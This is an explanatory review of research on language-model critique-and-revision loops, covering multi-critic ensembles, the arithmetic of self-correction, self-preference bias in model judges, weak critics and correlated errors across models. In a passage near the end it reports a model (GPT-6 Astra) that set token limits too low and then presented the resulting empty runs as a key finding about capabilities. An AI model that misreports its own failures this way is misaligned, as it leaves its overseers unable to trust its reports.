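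Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. A critic that disagrees must now label its objection as evidence, if it can cite code that contradicts the review, or otherwise as a concern. The reviewer must answer a concern by citing code that confirms or refutes the bug. In the leap-year example, critic B's remark that 1900 is divisible by 4 would be a concern, because it doesn't contradict critic A's rule. A would have to support the rule and could then keep its correction. With the new prompts, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five. Qiu and Gill measured this on the same 100 code changes that had exposed the problem, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

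### Too little criticism and too much

Critics often find nothing to criticise, as when ChatGPT reviewed its own mathematics solutions in the Self-Refine experiments. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, deal with this by asking the critic for exactly three flaws. This rules out an empty critique, and a reader can easily check the count. In all ten trials, a judging model preferred the revised text to the draft. But every trial used the same request for a software project plan, and GPT-5 was the writer, critic and judge. Freeman and colleagues also didn't test any other number of flaws. With a fixed count, a critic that finds only one flaw has to invent two more, and a critic that finds five has to leave two out.

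Critics already report many false faults without a quota. In *Cross-Context Review*, the best of the four review methods averaged 4.5 findings per piece of work, of which 3.1 were wrong. Asking for a second pass lowered the share of correct findings to 21%, compared with 26% for the corresponding single pass.

Encouraging critics to be harsh can also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues gave the MARS reviewers different personalities, such as conservative and aggressive. Accuracy fell in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset and rose in three. When the original answer was correct, aggressive reviewers often raised needless objections, which could lead the meta-reviewer to ask for harmful changes.

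Another safeguard is to separate errors that must be fixed from optional suggestions. *CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) uses a loop to turn annotated essays into formal models of their arguments. The critic works through a checklist and labels each point Error, Warning, Suggestion, Info or Accept, and only errors and warnings force another revision. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as both writer and critic, the critic accepted 34.6% of the first drafts and 91.3% of the argument models within five rounds. The critic's acceptance doesn't guarantee that a model is right. About a third of the relations in the accepted models didn't match the human annotations, though some of these may have been reasonable additions.

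Evidence from scientific peer review supports using severity labels. *PRISM* (2026) tested several AI systems that review research papers. One invented about 16% of the flaws it reported, but every invented flaw, from any system, was minor. A reviser that acted only on critical flaws would have ignored all the invented ones. Severity labels can't help with flaws that critics miss, though, and no system found more than 64% of the critical flaws.

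### Two meanings of "prompt refinement"

Mousavi and colleagues say that N-Critics refines the prompt, meaning that it adds critiques to the input for one answer only. Other researchers use similar terms for rewriting a standing prompt, which the model uses for every later question. For the leap-year question, a critique added to the input would state that 1900 wasn't a leap year, while a standing prompt might gain the line "Check for exceptions before applying a general rule." A bad critique spoils only one answer if it is added to the input, but it can affect all later answers if it is used to rewrite the standing prompt.

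Gallego tested a version of the second approach in which the model keeps notes in files. After each task, an evaluating model gives feedback, and the writing model turns it into a general rule. For example, it might turn a complaint that paragraph 2 lacked synesthetic language (descriptions that mix the senses) into a rule to prefer colours that sound and sounds that taste. Before the next task, the writing model lists its files by name and reads the ones that seem relevant. It can edit an old note that new feedback contradicts, so it combines critiques from different tasks as well as from different critics.

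Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each worked through sequences of three related writing tasks. After two rounds of feedback, their first drafts scored as well as or better than drafts they had criticised and revised on the spot. On a longer sequence of 12 mixed tasks, Claude scored 0.78 with notes and feedback and 0.52 without. The evaluator used the same hidden scoring guide for related tasks, so the models could gradually learn from the notes what the guide rewarded. That setup suits a company with a fixed house style, but the results don't show that the notes would help with unrelated questions.

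Some methods for rewriting standing prompts borrow the idea of a gradient from training, where it is a list of numbers that specifies how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. With a "textual gradient", a model reads a graded answer, describes how the answer should change and how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and then rewrites the prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested this analogy in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) by replacing the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones. If the feedback worked like a gradient, this should have produced much worse prompts.

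With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrong answers usually caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with unfamiliar operations. The main experiments, with 30 runs for each setting, had about a 79% chance of detecting a large drop, so they may have missed smaller ones. Melcer and colleagues think the rewritten prompts mostly contain general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and few lessons from particular questions.

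One of their best prompts shows how a false criticism can raise a score. In the logic puzzles, the model must work out which characters tell the truth, and sometimes the right answer for a character is "unknown". On one puzzle with an "unknown" answer, a critic's feedback wrongly stated that every character had a definite answer. The rewriting steps turned this into a rule never to accept "unknown" prematurely, on the grounds that these puzzles always have definite answers. Accuracy rose because the model usually answered "unknown" when it had stopped reasoning too soon. But some of the puzzles have no definite answer for every character, and on those the rule would push the model towards wrong answers. A standing prompt can pick up more false rules like this each time a model rewrites it.

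### Do revisers use what they are told?

In MARS, the choice of author mattered more than the choice of critics. On GPQA, with various mixtures of reviewers and meta-reviewers, GPT-3.5 as the author scored between 35% and 39%, while Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, scored between 42% and 46%. The author both writes the answer and revises it, so these scores don't show which step accounts for the difference.

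In each experiment in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the generator, the critic or the reviser and kept the other two at the largest size. They used six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1B to 27B. Every run had one critic and one round.

The models had five tasks: planning meetings under time constraints, summarising news articles, solving logic-grid puzzles, making programs run faster without breaking them, and filling in a missing sentence in a story. The table's middle columns give the difference between the best and worst scores as the size of one model changed, first for Qwen3 and then for Gemma 3. The last column gives the average gain from adding the smallest Qwen3 critic, compared with a reviser that received no critique.

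| Task | Generator | Critic | Reviser | Gain from a 0.6B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| News summaries | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 3.7 to 4.0 |

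The critic's size mattered least in all ten comparisons. The reviser's size mattered most in every Qwen3 comparison, but the generator's size mattered more in three of the five Gemma 3 comparisons. The story scores are GPT-4 ratings and the others are percentages, so the rows aren't all on the same scale.

Even a very small critic was much better than none, adding 9 to 11 points on the programming task, averaged over different sizes of generator or reviser. The reviser rewrote the draft with or without a critique, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the critique itself helped. This gain is much larger than the half-point that an off-the-shelf critic added over plain rewriting in Kim and colleagues' writing test. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because a critic can check a meeting plan against explicit constraints. But unlike Kim and colleagues, Yang and colleagues didn't test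 a stock critique that fits any draft, so some of the gain may have come from simply telling the reviser that the draft had faults.

To find out why larger critics added so little, the researchers rated samples of critiques from the 0.6B and 32B models by hand. On logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large critic's were not misleading. The large critic's main advantage was finding more errors. In one meeting plan, both critics flagged that a meeting with Ronald was 15 minutes too short, but only the large one flagged that a meeting with Nancy started before she was available. The final scores improved only modestly, which suggests that revisers didn't always use the extra comments.

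Small revisers sometimes made the draft worse. When the generator and critic were both Qwen3-32B, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size produced a worse result than the first draft. All 12 involved revisers of 8B or smaller, and the 0.6B reviser did worse than the draft on every task. Yang and colleagues examined 50 answers that the 0.6B reviser had spoiled. In 41 of them, the critique wasn't misleading, but the reviser changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply it. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored when given the same critique. An ensemble gives the reviser more comments to apply, so a weak reviser might make drafts even worse, but Yang and colleagues used only one critic and didn't test this.

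Larger models have the opposite problem of sticking to wrong answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution. A filter hid the correct answer in the feedback. The loop stopped at the first correct answer, so revision could never lower the score, although it can in real use.

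Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. All the models, including Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finished below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. The gap for the best models was 15 to 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points on GPQA. Detailed feedback still helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

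Jiang and colleagues then looked at the questions in four of the datasets that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after all ten attempts. They used o4-mini to classify the causes, and its labels agreed with human labels 96% of the time. Depending on the dataset and the version of Claude, between 62.8% and 100% of the failures came from not acting on clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest came from poor feedback. Some of these percentages may be based on very few questions, since one version's figures on GPQA, 85.7% and 14.3%, are consistent with as few as seven failures.

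This resistance is especially clear on multiple-choice questions. GPQA offers four options, so a model that picked a new one each time would always be right by the fourth attempt. But Jiang and colleagues found that models often returned to the same one or two choices on multiple-choice tests. Gradually raising the temperature barely helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the estimated limit.

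Jiang and colleagues couldn't explain the resistance. It wasn't clearly related to the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps or how well known the people and things in the question were. Different models got stuck on different questions, which suggests a loop could pass an error that one model can't fix to another, although they didn't test that.

Revisers were more responsive in other experiments. In *RefineBench* (2025), which covers 1,000 problems in 11 fields, most models improved significantly when they received feedback, but not when they tried to refine their own answers over five turns. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 95.6% of planted errors when Don-Yehiya and colleagues described the needed edit, whereas Jiang and colleagues hid the answer and left the model to work it out. Revisers probably follow a critique more reliably when it specifies the change than when they still have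 to solve the hard part.

Using a model to judge revisions can also hide the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted error only when given feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the revisions made with and without feedback and preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. When the weaker Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, it chose correctly in 80.9% of cases, probably because those errors were easier to detect. A loop that uses a model to choose between drafts can therefore discard a real correction, especially when the judge isn't much stronger than the reviser.

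## Can a model criticise its own answer, or does it need other critics?

Revising an answer after criticism can make a right answer wrong, so revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. This is true whether the critic is the model that wrote the answer or another model.

### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose a share p of the drafts is right. One round breaks a share r of the right drafts and repairs a share s of the wrong ones. The share of right answers is then

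p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s

Suppose a draft is right with probability p = 0.8, and a round of feedback makes a right draft wrong with probability r = 0.1 and corrects a wrong draft with probability s = 0.2. Of 100 drafts, 80 start out right, and the round makes 8 of them wrong. It corrects 4 of the other 20. That leaves 76 right answers, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76, even though the round is twice as likely to correct a wrong draft as to make a right one wrong.

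A round helps only when (1 − p)s is larger than pr, which means

s/r > p/(1 − p)

Suppose a generator is right with probability p, and the feedback loop spoils a right answer with probability r and fixes a wrong one with probability s. For the loop to improve accuracy, s must be larger than r at p = 0.5, more than 4 times as large at p = 0.8, and more than 19 times as large at p = 0.95. The better the generator, the more important it is that the critics leave right answers alone. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the loop would lower accuracy from 80% to 76% for one generator but raise it from 50% to 55% for a weaker one.

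If r and s stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches a level p* at which repairs and breaks cancel out. Setting p*r = (1 − p*)s gives

p* = s/(s + r)

In the example, p* is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − r − s, so after t rounds

pₜ = p* + (1 − r − s)ᵗ(p₀ − p*)

Accuracy in the example falls from 80% to 76%, 73% and 71%, and continues towards 67%. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the final level, so a generator that began at 20% would climb towards 67% too.

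Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on combinations of eight models and eight datasets. They estimated r and s from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predicted curves were close to the measured ones. They also replaced Llama3-8B's first answers so that accuracy started anywhere from 0% to 100%, and it always converged to the same level. When they prompted this model with "Are you sure?" on grade-school mathematics, the long-run level was below the starting accuracy, so revision made the answers worse.

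These tests used a very simple kind of self-correction, in which the model saw its previous answer and had to answer the question again. Yang and colleagues didn't test feedback from other models or tools. The formula may also overestimate the gains from many rounds. If r = 0 and s stays constant, it predicts that accuracy will climb to 100%. In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, the loop stopped at the first correct answer, so r was 0, but progress slowed after two to four rounds. This is probably because the loop corrects the easier questions first, so s falls as the harder ones remain.

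### Why self-correction made reasoning worse

Several early papers reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to the stopping rule. In experiments with two methods, RCI and Reflexion, the loop used the true answer to decide when to stop, so it could correct wrong answers but never change right ones. Real users can't apply this rule because they don't have the true answer.

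Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this advantage. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each, and both models answered 100 questions from HotpotQA.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Stopping at the true answer | Two rounds without the true answer |
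|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Some of the drops in the last column could be due to chance. The 1.2-point drop for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, for example, is about one standard error. But all six scores fell, and GPT-4 answered 13 fewer of its 200 GSM8K questions correctly.

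The largest drop was on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. It must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also corrected some mistakes. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test often seem relevant to the question, so a request to review the answer can push the model towards one of them.

The large gain on CommonSenseQA with the true answer is also less impressive than it looks, because each question has five options. Picking a new option at random after every wrong answer would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds, close to the 89.7% in the table.

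Llama-2-70B and GPT-4-Turbo both lost accuracy on GSM8K after reviewing their own answers, and the wording of the review request affected how much. After one round, Llama-2-70B fell from 62.0% to 58.0%, 46.5% or 43.5%, depending on which of three requests it received. GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points across the same requests.

Huang and colleagues found another problem in Self-Refine's task of writing a sentence that includes a long list of concepts. With Self-Refine's own prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they wrote a more informative prompt for the first draft, the drafts alone scored 81.8, and applying the Self-Refine loop lowered the score to 75.1. The feedback had mostly made up for instructions that the first prompt should have contained.

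Using copies of the generator as critics didn't solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems over two rounds, writing nine responses per problem, and reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

This study tested only chat models from 2023. Many newer models reason at length before they answer and may be better at judging their own work. The results are therefore strong evidence about how to test a feedback loop, but weaker evidence about what current models can do.

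### What can a critic add?

Kamoi and colleagues looked for conditions under which self-correction works. In research up to May 2024, they found no reliable evidence that a model could correct its answers to general tasks using only feedback that it had been prompted to write itself. They identified three situations in which correction did work:

- The critic has reliable information from outside, such as the result of running a program.
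- Developers have trained the model to give or use feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.
- Checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

A request to name politicians born in New York is an example of the third situation. The model can check each name on its own, which is easier than producing the whole list without a mistake, but most questions don't split so easily into parts that can be checked separately.

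Kamoi and colleagues also object to tests in which the first prompt leaves out a requirement that the feedback later includes. In many detoxification experiments, researchers don't tell the model to avoid harmful text until the feedback stage. The N-Critics toxicity test has this weakness, since Wizard-13B wrote its first drafts from the sentence openings alone.

*CRITIC*, the 2023 method that N-Critics resembles, shows what outside information can add. The model writes search queries about its own answer, reads the results and revises the answer. Gou and colleagues tested the method with and without search, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows their results for ChatGPT.

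| Exact match (%) | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Then self-criticism without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Then criticism with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Then criticism with search, wrong answers only | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |
| Answer written with search | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| Answer written with search, then criticism with search | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |

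Self-criticism without search added 0.4 to 3.4 points. Search raised the gain to 2.2 to 10.2 points, so most of the improvement came from information the model didn't have when it wrote the draft.

We can estimate r and s from the fourth row, where Gou and colleagues used the true answers to revise only the wrong drafts. On AmbigNQ, this raised the score by 17.8 points, repairing 37% of the wrong drafts. The version without the true answers scored 7.6 points lower, which suggests that it spoiled about 15% of the right drafts. On TriviaQA, r is about 30% and s about 8%. The ratio of s to r was better there, but the gain was smaller because far more of the first drafts were already right.

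Kamoi and colleagues point out that in methods like this, the model could use an available search engine for its first answer, and criticism might then add nothing. The last two rows show results for ReAct, a method in which the model searches while it works on its answer. Criticism still raised ReAct's score by 8.4 points on AmbigNQ, but lowered it by 1.2 on HotpotQA. The 11.8-point gain on TriviaQA is misleading, because ReAct's answers there were much worse than answers written without search, and criticism may mostly have corrected for that.

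Tools added less when the task was to write a program that solves a mathematics problem. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when the model could run its program during criticism, and to 77.0% when it couldn't. On TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.0% with the tool and 87.0% without it. But the older text-davinci-003 fell from 70.1% to 68.3% on GSM8K without the tool.

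These results are more mixed than Gou and colleagues' conclusion that models are unreliable judges of their own work. ChatGPT apparently found many of its programming mistakes by rereading, but it could do much less when it lacked a fact.

### Do models favour their own answers?

A model might overlook its mistakes because it can't detect them or because it is biased towards its own writing. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested three models as judges of news summaries. GPT-4 was much better than the two weaker models at recognising its own summaries. The study also measured whether judges gave their own summaries higher scores, a tendency called self-preference.

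Newer studies disagree about how common this is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank that a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank that outside judges give it. On one dataset, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

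Judges in the medical study also favoured answers from other models in their own family, about as much as they favoured their own answers. Having a smaller or newer model from the same company act as the critic may therefore not remove the bias.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, of 20 models, eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias towards its own output, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. So a developer can't assume that a particular model will favour its own answers.

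Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement. A model that gets a question wrong often fails to recognise the right answer when it acts as judge, even if a different model wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using other models of similar ability for comparison. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed almost all of the measured self-preference on average. Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, seven of the 11 models still significantly favoured their own answers.

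If the problem is bias, using a different model of the same ability as the critic should help. If the problem is poor judgement, a critic from another company may be just as likely to approve the error, and the loop needs a more capable critic or outside information.

A model can also misjudge its own mistake in practical work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, none of which met Epoch's standard for its employees.

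Self-preference doesn't always make a loop worse. A critic that is too lenient objects less often, so it repairs fewer wrong drafts but also breaks fewer right ones. This lowers accuracy only when the missing objections would have repaired more drafts than they broke. In the example with p = 0.8, halving both r and s gives an accuracy of 0.78 after one round instead of 0.76.

### One model as author and examiner

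A model can be a useful critic of its own work on some very hard problems. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which require complete proofs. One model fills every role:

1. It writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching a final answer, and asks for partial results if the model can't finish the proof.
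2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. With a new prompt, it acts as a verifier. It checks the proof step by step and reports each fault as a critical error or a gap in the justification, without trying to fix anything.
4. In an optional step, it reviews this report and deletes objections that are mistaken.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. It accepts a proof that passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

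Huang and Yang ran the procedure several times on a problem, hoping that each run would either produce a correct proof or report failure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, the procedure solved five of the six problems. They report this as 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. For comparison, they cite tests by MathArena, which evaluates models on mathematics competitions. In those tests, a model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

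This comparison has several weaknesses. Huang and Yang didn't match the amount of computation between the pipeline and the baseline. MathArena's human graders scored the baseline, while the evidence for the pipeline's results is the proofs that Huang and Yang published. Gemini also had hints for two problems at first, such as a suggestion to try induction, though it later used more computation to solve both without hints.

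A second test is more convincing because MathArena ran it independently, using the published code. On a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release, Gemini scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline. Those scores would have placed it 92nd and 3rd among 434 human contestants. The pipeline used more computation than Gemini alone, but a gain this large makes it hard to argue that self-criticism never works.

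Part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. The second step gave it more tokens to continue. Huang and Yang saw noticeable improvement at this stage, before they ran the verifier.

Requiring a proof to pass five checks also helps. Suppose the verifier misses a certain error 30% of the time, and each check is independent. The chance of missing it all five times is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But correct proofs can fail too. If the verifier wrongly objects to a correct proof 10% of the time, the proof's chance of passing all five checks is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is tolerable because a failed check leads to a revision or another run.

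Repeated checks by one model aren't fully independent. If the model doesn't know that a step is invalid, it may approve the step every time. Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they based this on experience and didn't measure it. They also expect a group of different models to catch subtle errors that one model misses, but leave this for future work.

Written proofs suit this kind of checking because every step is on the page, and the verifier can test each one without having to devise the proof. The task partly meets the third of Kamoi and colleagues' conditions, whereas a one-word answer to a trivia question gives the critic almost nothing to inspect.

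### Critics that are weaker than the generator

If checking is easier than solving, a weak model might be able to help a stronger one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* before training models with the critiques. A strong model answered, a weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it.

A 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-4 critiqued the 14-billion-parameter version's answers on GPQA Diamond, from the GPQA science test, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 AIME problems. Both Qwen models reasoned at length before answering. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

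| Correct (%) | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

On AIME, the number of problems solved in one attempt rose from 43 to 45, which could easily be chance. The result at least suggests that critiques from the weak Qwen model, which solved only 24 of the 60 problems alone, didn't make the stronger model worse. The gain on IFEval is much larger. Instructions such as a word limit are easy to check, so a small model can notice a violation even if it can't write a better answer itself.

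The comparison at 16 attempts gives the critiques an advantage, because each critiqued attempt uses two calls to the strong model instead of one. With four critiqued attempts against eight plain ones, which use the same number of these calls, the critiques were ahead on IFEval (84.6% to 75.5%) but behind on GPQA (77.3% to 81.3%) and AIME (81.7% to 83.3%). With eight critiqued attempts against 16 plain ones, they were also ahead on GPQA.

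Bad critiques removed the benefit of feedback. For each GPQA question, Jin and colleagues gave the strong model one critique with all 16 of its drafts. At least one revision was correct for 92.4% of questions when the critique had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one, and for 83.3% when it had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The second figure is slightly below the result with no critique. They needed the true answers to choose the critiques, and a critique that worked once may simply have hinted at the answer. The nine-point gap still shows that a critic's advice can matter even when, as Kim and colleagues found, the critic's size makes little difference.

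Jin and colleagues didn't test the strong model as its own critic or ask it to revise without a critique. Their results show that weak critiques can be useful, but not that a second model was necessary.

Microsoft's Critique feature, introduced in March 2026, pairs two strong models from different companies, with Claude reviewing GPT's drafts. Its DRACO result doesn't show whether GPT could review its own drafts as well as Claude does. A useful test would include a run with no reviewer and a run in which GPT reviews its own drafts with the same instructions and access to sources as Claude. If Claude's reviews led to better reports than GPT's, that would be evidence for using a different model. The advantage would probably have limits, since models from different companies also share some errors.

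## How much does each additional critic add?

If one critic from another developer can improve a draft, several might improve it more. The usual argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two options. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

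P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as n grows. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time have a majority that is right 78% of the time, and with nine voters this rises to 90%. If p is below one half, extra voters make things worse. At p = 0.4, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

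Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another voter's mistake more likely. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

### The effective number of critics

The correlation φ measures how much two critics' errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Suppose two critics each misjudge 30% of drafts. With independent errors, both misjudge the same draft 9% of the time. With φ = 0.391, this rises to 0.09 + 0.391 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 17%. When one critic is wrong, the other is also wrong 57% of the time, up from 30% with independent errors.

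A formula from survey statistics converts n correlated critics into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here φ is the mean correlation over all pairs. To derive the formula, suppose each critic's error has variance σ². The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m, while the average of n correlated errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)φ)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of critics, which approaches 1/φ as n grows.

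The value 0.391 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and gives these results:

| Critics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The second critic adds 0.44 of an independent critic, the fourth adds 0.16 and the ninth adds 0.04. This decline would fit the levelling off that Mousavi and colleagues reported at four critics, though they tested no more than four.

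### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two replies. For the first three datasets, the correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people.

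The table compares the panel's majority vote with the best single judge. The fourth column shows a simulation in which the judges keep their own error patterns but vote independently.

| Correct (%) | Panel of nine | Best single judge | If independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
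| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

The best judge beat the panel on three datasets and nearly tied with it on MNLI, but identifying the best judge requires an answer key. On MNLI, a judge picked at random would be right on 67.5% of the items on average, 4.5 points less than the panel's vote.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and this answer was right 90.9% of the time. With independent judges of the same quality, unanimous answers would be wrong about once in 5,000 cases instead of once in 11. Unanimous approval of a draft is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the critics were independent.

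More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, and also tried estimating each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent judges. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

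Rewording the prompt, changing the order of the options, and raising the temperature barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagree about many items. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. By the same measure, ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

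Much larger panels run into the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three sentence tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The panel's split of votes matched the split among human annotators as closely as the votes of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people did.

### Which models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would match more often than that.

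On these questions, two models from the same company matched about 2 points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, since two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, accuracy mattered less than company or architecture. The same difference in accuracy added 5 points, while sharing a company added 7 and sharing an architecture added 8.

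Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. When the researchers used one model to grade another, it marked the errors the two models shared as correct. A critic in a feedback loop can likewise approve a false statement if it shares the error of the model it is reviewing.

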